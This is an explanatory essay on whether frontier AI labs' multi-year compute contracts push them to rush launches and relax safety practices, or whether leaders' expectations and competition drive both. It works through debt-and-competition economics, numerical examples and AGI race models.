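# Do compute commitments make AI labs act aggressively, or do both follow from what their leaders believe?

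## What compute commitments are and what is disputed about them

A compute commitment is a company's promise to buy, rent or lease computing capacity over future years. Frontier AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, make these commitments because they need very large numbers of specialised chips, first to train a model and then to run it for customers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, account for most of the contract value in the tracker behind AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026).

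Anthropic reported purchase and lease obligations of $900.9 billion in November 2026, in an amended prospectus for its share sale. Most of that is for computing, and the payments run to 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). OpenAI's best-known number is a different sort of thing. In late 2025 an investor pressed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on how the company could afford $1.4 trillion of spending commitments. A few months later OpenAI was telling investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion by 2030, as Futurism reported. (That target may not have lasted. OpenAI prepared a presentation in July 2026 with about $856 billion for compute and infrastructure, though Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, warns that the two numbers may cover different categories.)

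A headline figure is the publicly announced size of a deal or plan, and it may include options, targets and non-binding letters. A binding obligation is the part that the company must pay under a signed contract. Anthropic's $900 billion total consists mostly of signed contracts, but not all of it is binding, since some leases can be ended early by the company or depend on a landlord getting permits. OpenAI, by contrast, could lower its plan by giving investors a new number.

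Critics of the labs say that the bills from compute commitments make them launch products quickly and with less caution. The rival explanation is that leaders who expect powerful AI soon would sign the contracts because of that belief, and would hurry even without the bills.

### Why labs buy capacity ahead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in an interview that a data centre takes one to two years to build and reserve (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Anthropic orders compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Commitments for electricity can last longer. A developer who builds a gas plant for one customer wants that customer to pay for decades, and some of Anthropic's power and data-centre arrangements have initial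 terms of 20 years.

So a lab has to estimate how much compute it will need, and its estimate can be too high or too low. Anthropic told investors that its customers have consistently wanted more compute than it could supply, and that it has underestimated its needs before. According to Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, a lab that buys too little must limit usage, put off new customers or buy scarcer and perhaps more expensive capacity elsewhere. Anthropic did the last of these in the third quarter of 2026, when it bought $5 billion of short-term compute. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from a $974 million profit in the previous quarter to a $567 million operating loss.

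Amodei describes guessing too high as the worse mistake. His example starts from revenue of around $10 billion a year, growing tenfold each year. Revenue would reach $1 trillion in two years, so in theory the company could order that much computing now for delivery in two years. But if revenue grows only fivefold a year, it reaches $250 billion, and the company still owes $1 trillion. Amodei said that a forecast that was off by a single year would also mean bankruptcy. He therefore plans around a scenario near the 10th percentile of growth, as EconoTimes reported, and accepts that Anthropic may have to turn some demand away.

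In the same February 2026 interview, Amodei said that AI systems amounting to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre could arrive in one to two years. He was much less sure when the revenue would follow, and allowed for anything up to five years. A lab's leaders can therefore expect powerful AI soon without expecting to be able to pay for it soon, and the size of a commitment depends on both expectations. This is a large part of why the dispute is hard to settle. A company that signs a ten-year contract has some view of the next ten years, so an observer who finds big contracts and haste in the same company will usually find strong expectations there too.

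### Who sells it, and what a lab signs

The largest sellers of compute are cloud companies, which own data centres and rent out the chips inside. Anthropic buys from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May 2026 from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have all invested in Anthropic, use its models and compete with it, and Anthropic warned investors that they could put their own computing needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

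Labs also bypass cloud providers and deal with the owners of buildings and the makers of chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement. Firms such as TeraWulf, Cipher and Hut 8 hold sites with large power connections and put up the buildings. The operator Fluidstack rents the finished space and supplies it to Anthropic. Lenders have agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a company created only for this deal, which buys chips designed by Google and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders, and if Anthropic stops paying, the chip maker Broadcom covers much of the shortfall. Anthropic's promise to pay, with Broadcom's support, was enough to raise most of the $35 billion needed. As a result, many lenders, landlords and suppliers now depend on Anthropic's future revenue.

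Labs and their suppliers use several kinds of document, and they do not bind to the same degree.

In a purchase contract, the lab agrees to buy a set amount of computing service, usually a minimum over several years, on machines the supplier owns. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, so the lab pays whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic's minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are take-or-pay, but it pays only as the suppliers deliver the capacity, so a late data centre also delays payment (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

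A lease gives the lab the use of a building or a set of machines for a fixed term. Chip leases tend to be short and building leases long. The Google chips are leased for five years, while Fluidstack rents space at TeraWulf's Lake Mariner site for an initial ten. According to Global Data Center Hub, Anthropic has begun leasing data-centre space early and committing to the chips later, which leaves the decision on chips, the more expensive part, open for longer. Some leases and purchase contracts also carry a termination right, which lets a party end the agreement early, usually after notice. A tenant with more capacity than it needs can try to resell it, and AIStockWire notes that tenants often resell leased capacity as cloud computing. The easier it is to end a contract or resell the capacity, the less pressure a contract of a given size can put on the lab.

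In a letter of intent, two parties say they plan to make a deal, but normally neither has to go through with it. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, signed one to invest $100 billion in OpenAI but ended up taking a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). Including the original figure in a total of "commitments" would have overstated that total by $70 billion.

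Capital spending is what a company spends on its own land, buildings and chips. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet and Meta spend vast amounts this way, while Anthropic spends relatively little, with $482 million going to property and equipment in the first half of 2026. A company that builds for itself can cut next year's budget and owe nothing more, apart from orders already placed and any loans, whereas a lab that rents has its future budgets partly fixed by contract. Comparing companies by "AI spending" therefore mixes money already spent with money that still has to be earned.

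### What counts as aggressive conduct

"Aggressive" is a more useful term when it refers only to observable choices that favour speed or revenue over caution, because critics can otherwise easily use it for whatever they dislike. Outsiders can look at four kinds of evidence for such choices, and each has problems.

The interval between releases is the easiest sign of aggressive behavior to measure. But shorter intervals do not necessarily mean that labs have become less careful, because research has sped up and a lab may release a small update under a new version number.

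The time given to safety testing before a launch is closer to what people worry about, but it is harder for outsiders to see because they often do not know when testers first got access to a model. Better tools can also get the same testing done in fewer days.

Changes to written safety policies leave a public record. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out which precautions the company will take as its models become more capable. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some of the policy's numerical thresholds with more qualitative ones, and SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. The commentary *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* points out that every loosening came at a higher company valuation, but this correlation has several possible explanations. The same commentary notes that from the first version Anthropic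 had reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them, which suggests that the company was already considering its rivals well before its largest compute bills.

Another category is product decisions made for revenue, such as OpenAI's decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman's "code red" of late 2025, when he told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT and delay other projects, is a less clear example because Futurism attributes it to stronger competition. These decisions are the most likely to respond to a large compute bill but the least informative about safety, since a chatbot with advertisements may have been tested as much as one without.

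### The claim and its rivals

The claim under test is that compute commitments cause labs to act aggressively. On this account, a lab that signs for capacity must make scheduled payments with money from customers or investors. To raise that money, it launches sooner, tests for less time, relaxes a rule that stands in the way, or sells something it would otherwise have held back. Anthropic has acknowledged the need for revenue. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company told investors it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. That statement is about revenue, and it comes from a document meant to warn investors of risks. Separate evidence is needed to show that the need for revenue makes a lab less cautious.

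One rival explanation is that leaders' beliefs cause both the compute commitments and the aggressive behavior. Leaders who think that powerful AI is a few years away, and that it matters a great deal who builds it, will want to move quickly and to have as much computing as they can pay for. The commitments and the aggression would then appear to cause each other, but the same leaders would still hurry without the contracts.

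Competition or customer demand could also lead labs both to commit to compute and to act aggressively, without any special beliefs about the future. A lab that fears losing customers to a rival has reason to reserve chips and release its next model before the rival does. Anthropic claims in its October 2026 prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to speed up its own development, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) by Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI industry. He concluded that Anthropic did not intend to slow down alone. OpenAI emphasized customers when it announced new investment in February 2026, describing demand as surging in *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) and naming compute as one of three things it needed to meet that demand. A company raising money has reason to emphasize demand, but Anthropic's short-term purchases of compute in the third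 quarter suggest that the shortage was real, since it paid for them with its profit.

The remaining possibility is that commitments change leaders' beliefs. A leader who has signed for ten years of capacity has to persuade lenders, staff and shareholders that the demand will come, and may become more certain of it as a result. An interviewer would find the belief sincere and might conclude that it explained both the contracts and the haste, when the contracts had helped to produce it.

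These explanations can all be partly true, and it is hard to tell how much each contributes. The best evidence would be a natural experiment, an event that changes one suspected cause while leaving the others roughly the same. If a lab shed half its compute commitments while its leaders' expectations stayed the same, it should become more patient if the commitments were pushing it to act aggressively, but not if its leaders' beliefs were behind both. However, labs often shed commitments because someone's expectations have changed, which makes the causes hard to separate.

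The answer affects whether a government could make labs more careful by limiting the size or length of their compute contracts. If labs rush because they have to pay for these contracts, a limit would make them less hurried. If the contracts have been strengthening leaders' beliefs, a limit might also help, but slowly. If beliefs or competition cause both the contracts and the rush, leaders would be as hurried as before. Having fewer chips could still slow them down, but not because they had less debt.

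Another approach would change how labs use their computing capacity and leave their contracts as they are. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, propose that labs disclose how they divide their capacity, that auditors check the disclosures, and that labs then move capacity out of research that makes models more capable. In their worked example, the share for that research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. If customers buy the extra capacity, the lab may find its bills easier to pay.

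In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a lab in this position, which must divide a committed stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, taking compute for safety research from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but taking it from capability research delays them. A lab worried about its bills should be more reluctant to take compute from paying customers, and a lab whose leaders think powerful AI is close should be more reluctant to take it from capability research.

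## How a fixed compute bill could change a lab's decisions

One reason to doubt that compute bills make labs hurry is that if a lab owes the same amount whether it launches a model this month or next quarter, the bill cannot favour either choice. Arkes and Blumer, who studied how people treat money they have already spent, write that "sunk costs are irrelevant to current decisions". They quote a nuclear industry executive who wanted to start building as many plants as possible because he believed nobody would stop the work once a million tons of steel and concrete were in the ground. Arkes and Blumer allow that he may have been right about how people behave, but they call the reasoning irrational. A half-built plant is worth finishing only if the finished plant is worth more than the money still to be spent on it.

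A compute bill that a lab cannot escape drops out of the comparison between its options, as a sunk cost would, even though the lab has yet to pay most of it. Suppose a lab can launch a model now, or wait and test it first. Launching now earns $100 billion with probability 0.7 and $40 billion with probability 0.3, perhaps because a fault that testing would have caught drives customers away. The average is $82 billion. Waiting earns $85 billion for certain, so with no compute bill the lab should wait. With a bill of $30 billion, waiting leaves $55 billion and launching leaves an average of $52 billion, so waiting is still better by $3 billion. That difference is the same for a bill of any size, as long as the owners pay it in full whatever happens.

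Companies do not always ignore sunk costs. Guenzel (2025), in *In Too Deep*, studied mergers in which the buyer had agreed to pay a fixed number of its own shares, so stock market swings after the signing changed the price by chance. Buyers who happened to pay more kept the business for longer. A rise in cost from the lower to the upper quartile cut the rate at which they later sold it by 8% to 9%. A lab that has paid a lot for a data centre may likewise be slow to give it up. But Negrini, Riedl and Wibral (2022), in *Sunk cost in investment decisions*, found the opposite in an experiment with real money, where people who had invested more at the start were less likely to continue. The usual bias appeared only when they asked people about imaginary cases. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that reacting to past costs is often rational anyway, because those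 costs carry information, affect reputations or leave a firm short of money and time. A shortage of money is the most likely of these to matter to a lab with a large compute bill.

### What bankruptcy protection does to the choice

The owners of a limited company can lose what they put in, but nobody can make them pay the company's remaining debts. Suppose the lab's bill rises to $80 billion. If the lab waits, it earns $85 billion and keeps $5 billion. If it launches and the launch goes well, it earns $100 billion and keeps $20 billion. If the launch goes badly, it earns $40 billion and goes bankrupt, and the owners get nothing instead of losing $40 billion. Launching is therefore worth 0.7 × $20 billion = $14 billion to the owners, against $5 billion for waiting, so they prefer to launch.

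The suppliers would have received the full 80 if the lab had waited, but launching cuts their expected payment to 68. The owners gain 9 and the suppliers lose 12, and the difference of 3 is the amount by which waiting was the better choice to begin with.

| Compute bill ($bn) | Owners' expected return from launching now | Owners' return from waiting | Suppliers' expected loss if the lab launches |
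|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 85 | 0 |
| 30 | 52 | 55 | 0 |
| 40 | 42 | 45 | 0 |
| 50 | 35 | 35 | 3 |
| 80 | 14 | 5 | 12 |

The choice flips at a bill of 50. Bankruptcy protection saves the owners whatever part of the bill a bad launch leaves unpaid, which is the bill minus 40, and a bad launch happens three times in ten. At a bill of 50 the protection is worth 0.3 × 10 = 3, just enough to cancel the advantage of waiting. If the lab with a bill of 80 can cancel or resell half its capacity at no loss, its bill falls to 40 and waiting wins again, by 45 to 42. It would need to shed only a little more than 30 of the 80. (This supposes that the lab can earn as much with the smaller capacity, which is more likely for machines it was not using.)

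With a bill of 80, the owners also have no financial reason to care how bad a bad launch is, because they get nothing whether it earns 40 or zero. A test that made a bad launch less damaging would greatly benefit the suppliers and the public, but it would benefit the owners financially only if it also made bankruptcy less likely.

Jensen and Meckling (1976) gave this argument its classic form in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*. They wrote that no lender would put $100 million into a firm whose owner had invested $10,000, because the owner would take long shots, keeping most of the winnings and leaving most of the losses with the lender. They compared this to playing poker with borrowed money and a very small stake of one's own. In their formal version, an owner can choose between two projects that cost the same and are worth the same on average, but one is riskier. The owner's shares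 work like an option to buy the firm back from the lenders for the amount of the debt, and an option is worth more when the outcomes are more spread out. So an owner who borrows for the safe project gains by switching to the risky one. The owner can gain even if the risky project is worth less, as long as the lenders lose more than the firm as a whole does. The lab with a bill of 80 is in this position, because its suppliers lose 12 and the whole enterprise loses 3.

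Lenders can anticipate this temptation, so Jensen and Meckling expected them to pay less for the debt from the start, which leaves the owner bearing the cost. In the $34.5 billion loan behind Anthropic's leased Google chips, the lenders who rank last and have no guarantee from Broadcom get 8.5% interest, against 5.75% for most of those who rank ahead and have one, according to Epoch AI. But a higher interest rate doesn't remove the temptation, because once the lab has signed, the extra interest adds to its bill and moves the lab closer to the point where its choice changes.

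Jensen and Meckling also quote the economists Fama and Miller, who held that conflicts between lenders and shareholders were probably unimportant in practice because investments worth more than they cost usually benefit both groups. Jensen and Meckling replied that this was a question for evidence. In the example, Fama and Miller are right about any bill under 50. Studies that measure the effect of debt in other industries could show how often firms pass such a point.

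### Debt and rivalry

Jensen and Meckling's model has no competitors. Brander and Lewis (1986), in *Oligopoly and Financial Structure*, studied how debt affects two competing firms. Each firm decides how much to borrow and then how much to produce, before it knows how good the market will be. Its profit R depends on its own output, its rival's output and a random term z, where a higher z means a better market. Shareholders receive R − D, where D is the debt, if z is above the break-even level at which R equals D. Below that level, the lenders take all of R.

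The firm produces up to the point where one more unit adds nothing to profit, averaged over the market conditions z that matter to its shareholders. More debt raises the break-even level, which removes the worst markets from that average. In what Brander and Lewis call the normal case, extra output pays best in good markets and loses money in bad ones, so removing the bad ones raises the average and the firm produces more. They compare it to a football team that is behind late in the game and takes chances it would normally avoid, because it can't do worse than lose. The rival expects the indebted firm to produce more and cuts its own output, so a little debt can be worth taking on for that effect alone. But if both firms borrow, both produce too much, and the shareholders of both might be better off if the lenders ran the companies.

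An AI lab's "output" could be the number of models it releases or how early it releases them. Brander and Lewis wrote that they could have analysed competition in research or advertising just as well. But whether debt makes a firm compete harder depends on whether the extra effort is more profitable in strong markets or weak ones. For example, an indebted firm does less of the advertising that works best in a slack market, since its shareholders gain little from doing better in markets that bankrupt the firm anyway. A large compute bill should therefore make a lab hurry more if it is trying to catch a boom, but less if it is mainly trying to keep its customers in a slump.

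Other economists have changed the assumptions and got different answers. Povel and Raith (2004) list three models in which debt makes firms more aggressive, including Brander and Lewis's, two in which it makes them less aggressive, and one in which it can do either. In *Product Market Competition and Optimal Debt Contracts*, lenders know less than the borrower and choose the best contract for that situation. The cost of the resulting finance outweighs the effect Brander and Lewis found, so indebted firms compete less aggressively. Another objection is that the lender and the borrower can rewrite the contract whenever both would gain. *Financial Contracts as Lasting Commitments* applies this to the Brander and Lewis model and finds that renegotiation can undo the effect of the debt if both sides know the same things, but generally not if one side knows more. A lab is in the second situation,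 because it knows far more than its landlord about what its next model can do.

### The opposite danger, doing too little

Myers (1976) showed in *Determinants of Corporate Borrowing* that debt can also make a firm pass up good investments, a problem economists now call debt overhang. A firm without debt invests whenever the result is worth more than the outlay. A firm with debt that falls due later must also pay its lenders out of the result, so its shareholders put in money only if the result is worth more than the outlay and the debt together. Suppose a lab with no other assets owes 8 and could spend 10 on something that would be worth 15. The shareholders would put in 10 and get back 7, so they refuse, and a gain of 5 is lost.

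For an AI lab, the investment worth 15 could be a year of safety research that makes later models easier to sell, or it could be the next model, so debt overhang could make the lab less careful or just slower. Debt overhang arises only if the debt is still outstanding when the chance to invest comes up. Anthropic's payments run to 2045, so some of its bill will be outstanding for nearly every decision it makes in the next two decades. Myers also argued that a company can safely borrow less against its growth opportunities than against assets it already has, and most of a young AI lab's value lies in what it may do later.

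Myers thought it practically impossible to fix the problem by contract. Lenders could demand that the firm take every worthwhile project, but only the managers know what a project is worth, and they can choose to be pessimistic about it. He wrote that "no sane lawyer" would try to draft such a clause.

There is also an opposite effect when the company already has the money to spend on caution. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an article on insuring AI developers, cites the economists Beard and Shavell for the point that a firm with few assets may find care cheap. If an accident would bankrupt the firm, the money it spends on preventing one would otherwise go to the victims or to suppliers with unpaid bills. A lab close to bankruptcy might therefore spend its remaining cash freely on testing while its shareholders refuse to put in any more.

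### Pressure without any risk of bankruptcy

A lab can also run out of cash before its revenue arrives. Waiting earns 85 in the example, but if the 85 comes in September and the bill of 30 is due in June, the lab needs a loan for three months. Normally someone will lend against the expected 85. If no one will, perhaps because lenders cannot tell a careful lab from a failing one, the lab has to launch early even though its bill is well under 50.

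Anthropic does not seem close to this. Mowshowitz, reading its October 2026 filing, found that it had about $131 billion on hand out of $141 billion raised, and that its operations had brought in $3.9 billion in cash over the first half of the year. But he also counted roughly $800 billion in compute commitments, about six times its cash on hand. These come due over many years, and Anthropic will need revenue it has yet to earn to pay for them. The company has been trying to make that revenue steadier. Kahn reports that it offers business customers lower prices for non-cancellable multi-year contracts with fixed minimum payments. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come. A lab that does this accepts lower prices to help cover its bill, and does not have to cut testing time.

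Capacity that a lab has already paid for costs almost nothing extra to use, and this changes decisions even at a very rich company. A lab that rents computing by the hour would not launch a product that brings in 6 and needs computing that costs 10. Under a take-or-pay contract with machines standing idle, the lab pays the 10 whether or not it launches, so launching leaves it 6 better off. Brander and Lewis mention a related result from earlier work, that a firm can commit itself to competing harder by investing in equipment that makes each extra unit cheaper to produce. However, idle machines are just as free to use for safety testing. And if customers are waiting for capacity, any other use of the machines costs the lab the revenue it could have earned by selling that time.

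Finally, a condition in a financing agreement could push a lab to launch. If investors promised a payment worth 5 to the lab's owners for launching by a given date, launching would be worth 87 against 85 for waiting, and the lab would launch even with no bill and no risk of bankruptcy. The lenders on Anthropic's chip loan release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year, as the equipment arrives, according to Epoch AI, so the stages don't depend on launching a model. Lenders may even prefer caution. Jensen and Meckling describe limits on dividends and further borrowing as common conditions in bonds, and Brander and Lewis found that in the normal case lenders want less output than shareholders do, since lenders bear the losses in bad markets and gain nothing extra in good ones.

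### How far a take-or-pay contract resembles debt

All these models are about borrowed money, but most of what labs have signed is for services. A take-or-pay contract resembles a loan in the way that matters most for the argument, because the buyer owes a fixed sum even if its business shrinks. When electricity companies buy power under long contracts, the credit-rating agency Standard & Poor's counts part of what they owe as debt. It sorted the contracts by what happens if the seller fails to deliver. Under those it called take-or-pay, the buyer owes the money "hell or high water", and the agency typically counted at least 50% of the obligation. Under those it called take-and-pay, the buyer owes less if the seller delivers less, and the agency counted only 5% or 10% for many of them.

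Anthropic's minimum payments to its cloud suppliers belong partly to each group. The payments start only on delivery, so the company has some protection if a data centre is late. It has none against weak demand, because once the machines are running it owes the minimum however few customers it has. Rating agencies also differ on leases. According to IFR, a bond-market news service, Moody's counted $969 billion of lease commitments at five large technology companies, more than two-thirds of it not yet on their balance sheets, and disagreed with Standard & Poor's over how to treat data-centre leases of this kind.

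Unlike a lender, which has already handed over the money, a compute supplier still has the machines. If the lab goes bankrupt, the supplier can rent them to somebody else and lose much less than 12. This doesn't make the lab's owners more careful, since they get nothing in a bankruptcy whatever the supplier recovers. The lab may even get less supervision, because a supplier that can easily find another customer has less reason to monitor it.

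The other main difference is that labs can end some compute contracts early. According to a SpaceX filing quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, a total of more than $40 billion, but either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. For the purposes of the example, Anthropic's fixed bill under that contract is three months' payments, or less than $4 billion. How much of its other compute commitments it could cancel in the same way depends on each contract's terms.

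### When a heavy bill makes a lab more careful

The lab in the example leaves its machines idle while it waits. A real lab that is short of capacity, as Anthropic has been, can use them to serve existing customers. Gan quotes Anthropic's description of its computing as "a single, fungible pool", which it can direct to research, model development, customers or internal use. According to Kahn, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research in the first half of 2026 and only $2.4 billion on serving its customers. If selling some of the research capacity during a delay brought in another 5, waiting would earn 90 instead of 85, and the bill at which the lab's choice flips would rise from 50 to about 67.

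Some of the capacity may not be suitable. Anthropic warned investors that its leased infrastructure could become a poor fit if its needs change, and Gan analyzes the extreme case in which none of the computing freed from research can serve customers. More importantly, the extra 5 exists only while customers are waiting. Nobody buys the spare capacity in a slump, when the bill is hardest to pay.

The example also ignores the lab's value to its owners after the bill falls due. Suppose the lab's future is worth 50 to them if it survives and nothing if it goes bankrupt. With a bill of 80, waiting is now worth 5 + 50 = 55, while launching is worth 14 plus a 70% chance of the 50, or 49. The lab waits, as it would for any future worth more than 30. This is the best reason to expect a heavily committed lab to be careful, and it grows stronger as the company becomes more valuable. The risk of a damaged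 reputation has a similar effect. Since so many of Anthropic's customers are free to leave, a bad launch would cost it revenue quickly.

But if the bill rises to 90, the valuable future has the opposite effect. Waiting earns only 85, so the careful lab is certain to go bankrupt and lose the future worth 50. Launching gives it a 70% chance of keeping 10 and that future, an expected value of 42. The more the owners value the company's survival, the more they want to gamble. Brander and Lewis (1988), in *Bankruptcy cost and the theory of oligopoly*, found a comparable pattern when they added bankruptcy costs to their model. With proportional costs, output first falls and then rises as debt grows. With a fixed cost, more debt gives firms a reason to produce more.

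A company with a future worth 50 should not have to go bankrupt over a shortfall of 5. If investors put in the missing 5 in return for shares, the careful lab survives and waiting is worth 45 to its owners, a little more than launching. Investors would not rescue the lab after a bad launch, because the shortfall would then be 50, as much as the lab's future is worth. So whether the lab gambles depends on whether investors will fund it while it waits. If they will pay only for a new model, the lab again faces the pressure that critics describe.

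The arithmetic also depends on managers choosing whatever is best for shareholders, which Brander and Lewis adopt as the natural assumption. Anthropic told investors in its share-sale filing, *Form S-1* (2026), that as a public benefit corporation it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the directors. A board that counted the suppliers' losses along with the owners' gains would compare 82 with 85 at every size of bill, and would wait. Mowshowitz doubts that the trust would act as a check on safety, and expects the founders to run the company for as long as enough of them stay. If they believe that the world will be safer with their company at the frontier, they will value its survival at far more than 50. That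 would make them more careful than ordinary owners while they can pay the bill by waiting, and more willing to gamble if they cannot.

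## How beliefs and competition could produce the same pattern

A leader who expects powerful AI within a few years has a reason to reserve computing capacity now, because a data centre takes one to two years to build. The same leader has a reason to hurry if the first company to build powerful AI will win most of the customers, or most of the say over how people use it, because a rival might get there first during an extra month of testing. The leader's expectations would then cause both the contracts and the hurry.

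*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies this reasoning to the whole industry. It treats AI firms as rational actors who believe that winning the race is "tantamount to deciding the fate of humanity", a belief that affects their behaviour whether or not it is true. As evidence that firms neglect catastrophic risks, the article cites reports that leading firms rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. Critics of compute contracts could cite the same reports. The article also predicts that competition will make firms more careful about many kinds of accident, so if it is right, firms should rush mainly their precautions against catastrophes.

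Expecting powerful AI soon does not by itself justify the largest contracts, because Amodei argues that the revenue may come too late to pay for them. When Dwarkesh Patel objected on his podcast that a rival might buy a trillion dollars' worth of computing a year, Amodei granted that having that much would bring some gain, but said the rival might go bankrupt first. Two leaders with the same view of the technology could therefore sign contracts of very different sizes.

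### One hundred invented lab-quarters

Suppose an observer records 100 lab-quarters, each covering three months at one lab. In 50 of them the lab's leaders strongly expect powerful AI soon, and in the other 50 they don't. Leaders who expect it usually sign large compute contracts and move fast 80% of the time. The others usually don't sign and move fast 20% of the time. Within each group, signing a contract makes no difference to how often leaders move fast.

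| Leaders' belief | Contracts | Lab-quarters | Fast | Share that are fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Large | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| High | Small | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Low | Large | 10 | 2 | 20% |
| Low | Small | 40 | 8 | 20% |

An observer who doesn't know what the leaders believe sees only the combined rows. Of the 50 lab-quarters with large contracts, 34 (68%) are fast, compared with 16 (32%) of the 50 without. Large contracts seem to about double the chance that a lab moves fast, although they have no effect in this example.

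The usual remedy is to compare only leaders who have the same beliefs. But outsiders know those beliefs mostly from interviews and essays, and they will misjudge some of them. Suppose an observer mislabels one lab-quarter in five, at random. Among the lab-quarters labelled high-belief, 76% of those with large contracts are fast, against 50% of the rest. Among those labelled low-belief, the figures are 50% and 24%. Adjusting for these labels reduces the gap from 36 points to about 26. So a modest link between contracts and speed that remains after a rough adjustment for beliefs is weak evidence that the contracts matter.

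*Talk, Walk, and Market Response* (2026) finds a similar pattern in real data on Chinese companies. Companies that talked more about AI also invested more in it over the next four quarters, but the link disappeared when the analysis compared each company only with itself at other times. Lasting differences between the companies probably explain the original pattern, as the leaders' beliefs do in the invented example.

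*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) treats the spending of large technology firms as an implicit forecast of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. It adds that firms may also spend because they fear a rival, or because a few rich companies have few better uses for their money. Spending also can't be used to measure beliefs when testing the effect of contracts, because every lab with large contracts would count as a high-belief lab. No lab could then show how large contracts affect a leader who expects little from AI.

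### A race with no bills in it

Competition can make firms rush even in a model with no compute contracts. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) assumes that firms see enormous value in being first to AGI, and that AGI might cause a catastrophe ("doom"). Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom but delays the firm.

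If the same total resources are split among more firms, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. The industry as a whole moves faster, and AGI is more dangerous when it comes. Past a certain number of firms, each would expect to lose from AGI, but they race anyway. Dziuda explains in a 2026 article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy, where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, that a catastrophe harms a firm whether or not it joins the race, so it may as well join and hope to win.

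In an example with invented numbers, two firms each decide whether to race. Winning is worth 60, and a catastrophe costs each firm 100, whichever of them causes it. If both race, the chance of catastrophe is 40%, and each is equally likely to win if it doesn't happen, so each expects 0.6 × 0.5 × 60 − 0.4 × 100 = −22. If only one races, the chance of catastrophe falls to 30%. The firm that races expects 0.7 × 60 − 0.3 × 100 = 12, and the other expects −30. If neither races, both get 0. Each firm therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. If both firms must also pay 10 for computers they have ordered and cannot return, every expected payoff falls by 10 and neither firm changes its decision.

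A compute contract gives a lab more chips as well as a bill. In Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors' model, giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. When there are few rivals, firms use some of the extra resources for safety and the risk falls, but when there are many, the risk rises. A lab that signs a large contract could therefore speed up because it has more chips, even if it isn't worried about paying for them, and in a market with few firms it could become safer at the same time.

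Amodei described a version of this on the podcast. A lab first decides how much computing to buy, and demand then determines how much of it customers use. If demand is lower than the lab expected, more computing is left for research, so the lab trains stronger models and loses money. An outsider who saw the losses and the faster research together could conclude that the losses had made the lab rush. The two effects start at different times. Extra machines can't speed up research until the supplier delivers them, a year or more after signing, while worry about the bill can begin at once.

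Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors take each firm's resources as given, so their model explains haste but not the contracts. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms choose when to invest as well as when to deploy. Under some conditions, fear of losing to a rival makes them do both as fast as they can, even though they expect to lose money. Competition is then the common cause of both the contracts and the haste, but its effect still depends on beliefs, because a leader who thought the prize was small would have no reason to race for it.

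Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much of labs' haste comes from competition. Three labs in his model race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, but would take 69 under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff. Each lab counts only a third of the danger it creates, because the other two bear the rest, and it slightly prefers money now to money later. If these were its only reasons to hurry, it would accept another month of delay whenever that lowered the cumulative hazard, a running total of the risk of catastrophe, by more than 0.0075. At racing speed, a month of delay lowers it by 0.083, so a lab with nothing to win by arriving first would slow down a great deal. Gan concludes that competition supplies the rest of the motive to hurry.

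But Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs in the model would put half of their computing into research, which was the speed he had assumed for them. Anything his other two reasons could not explain therefore counts as competition. Compute bills do not appear in the labs' payoffs. If bills are part of the reason why real labs hurry, a model built this way would attribute their effect to the contest. (The 18 months and the assumed risk of catastrophe, 75% at full speed, also come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and Gan calls the results illustrative.)

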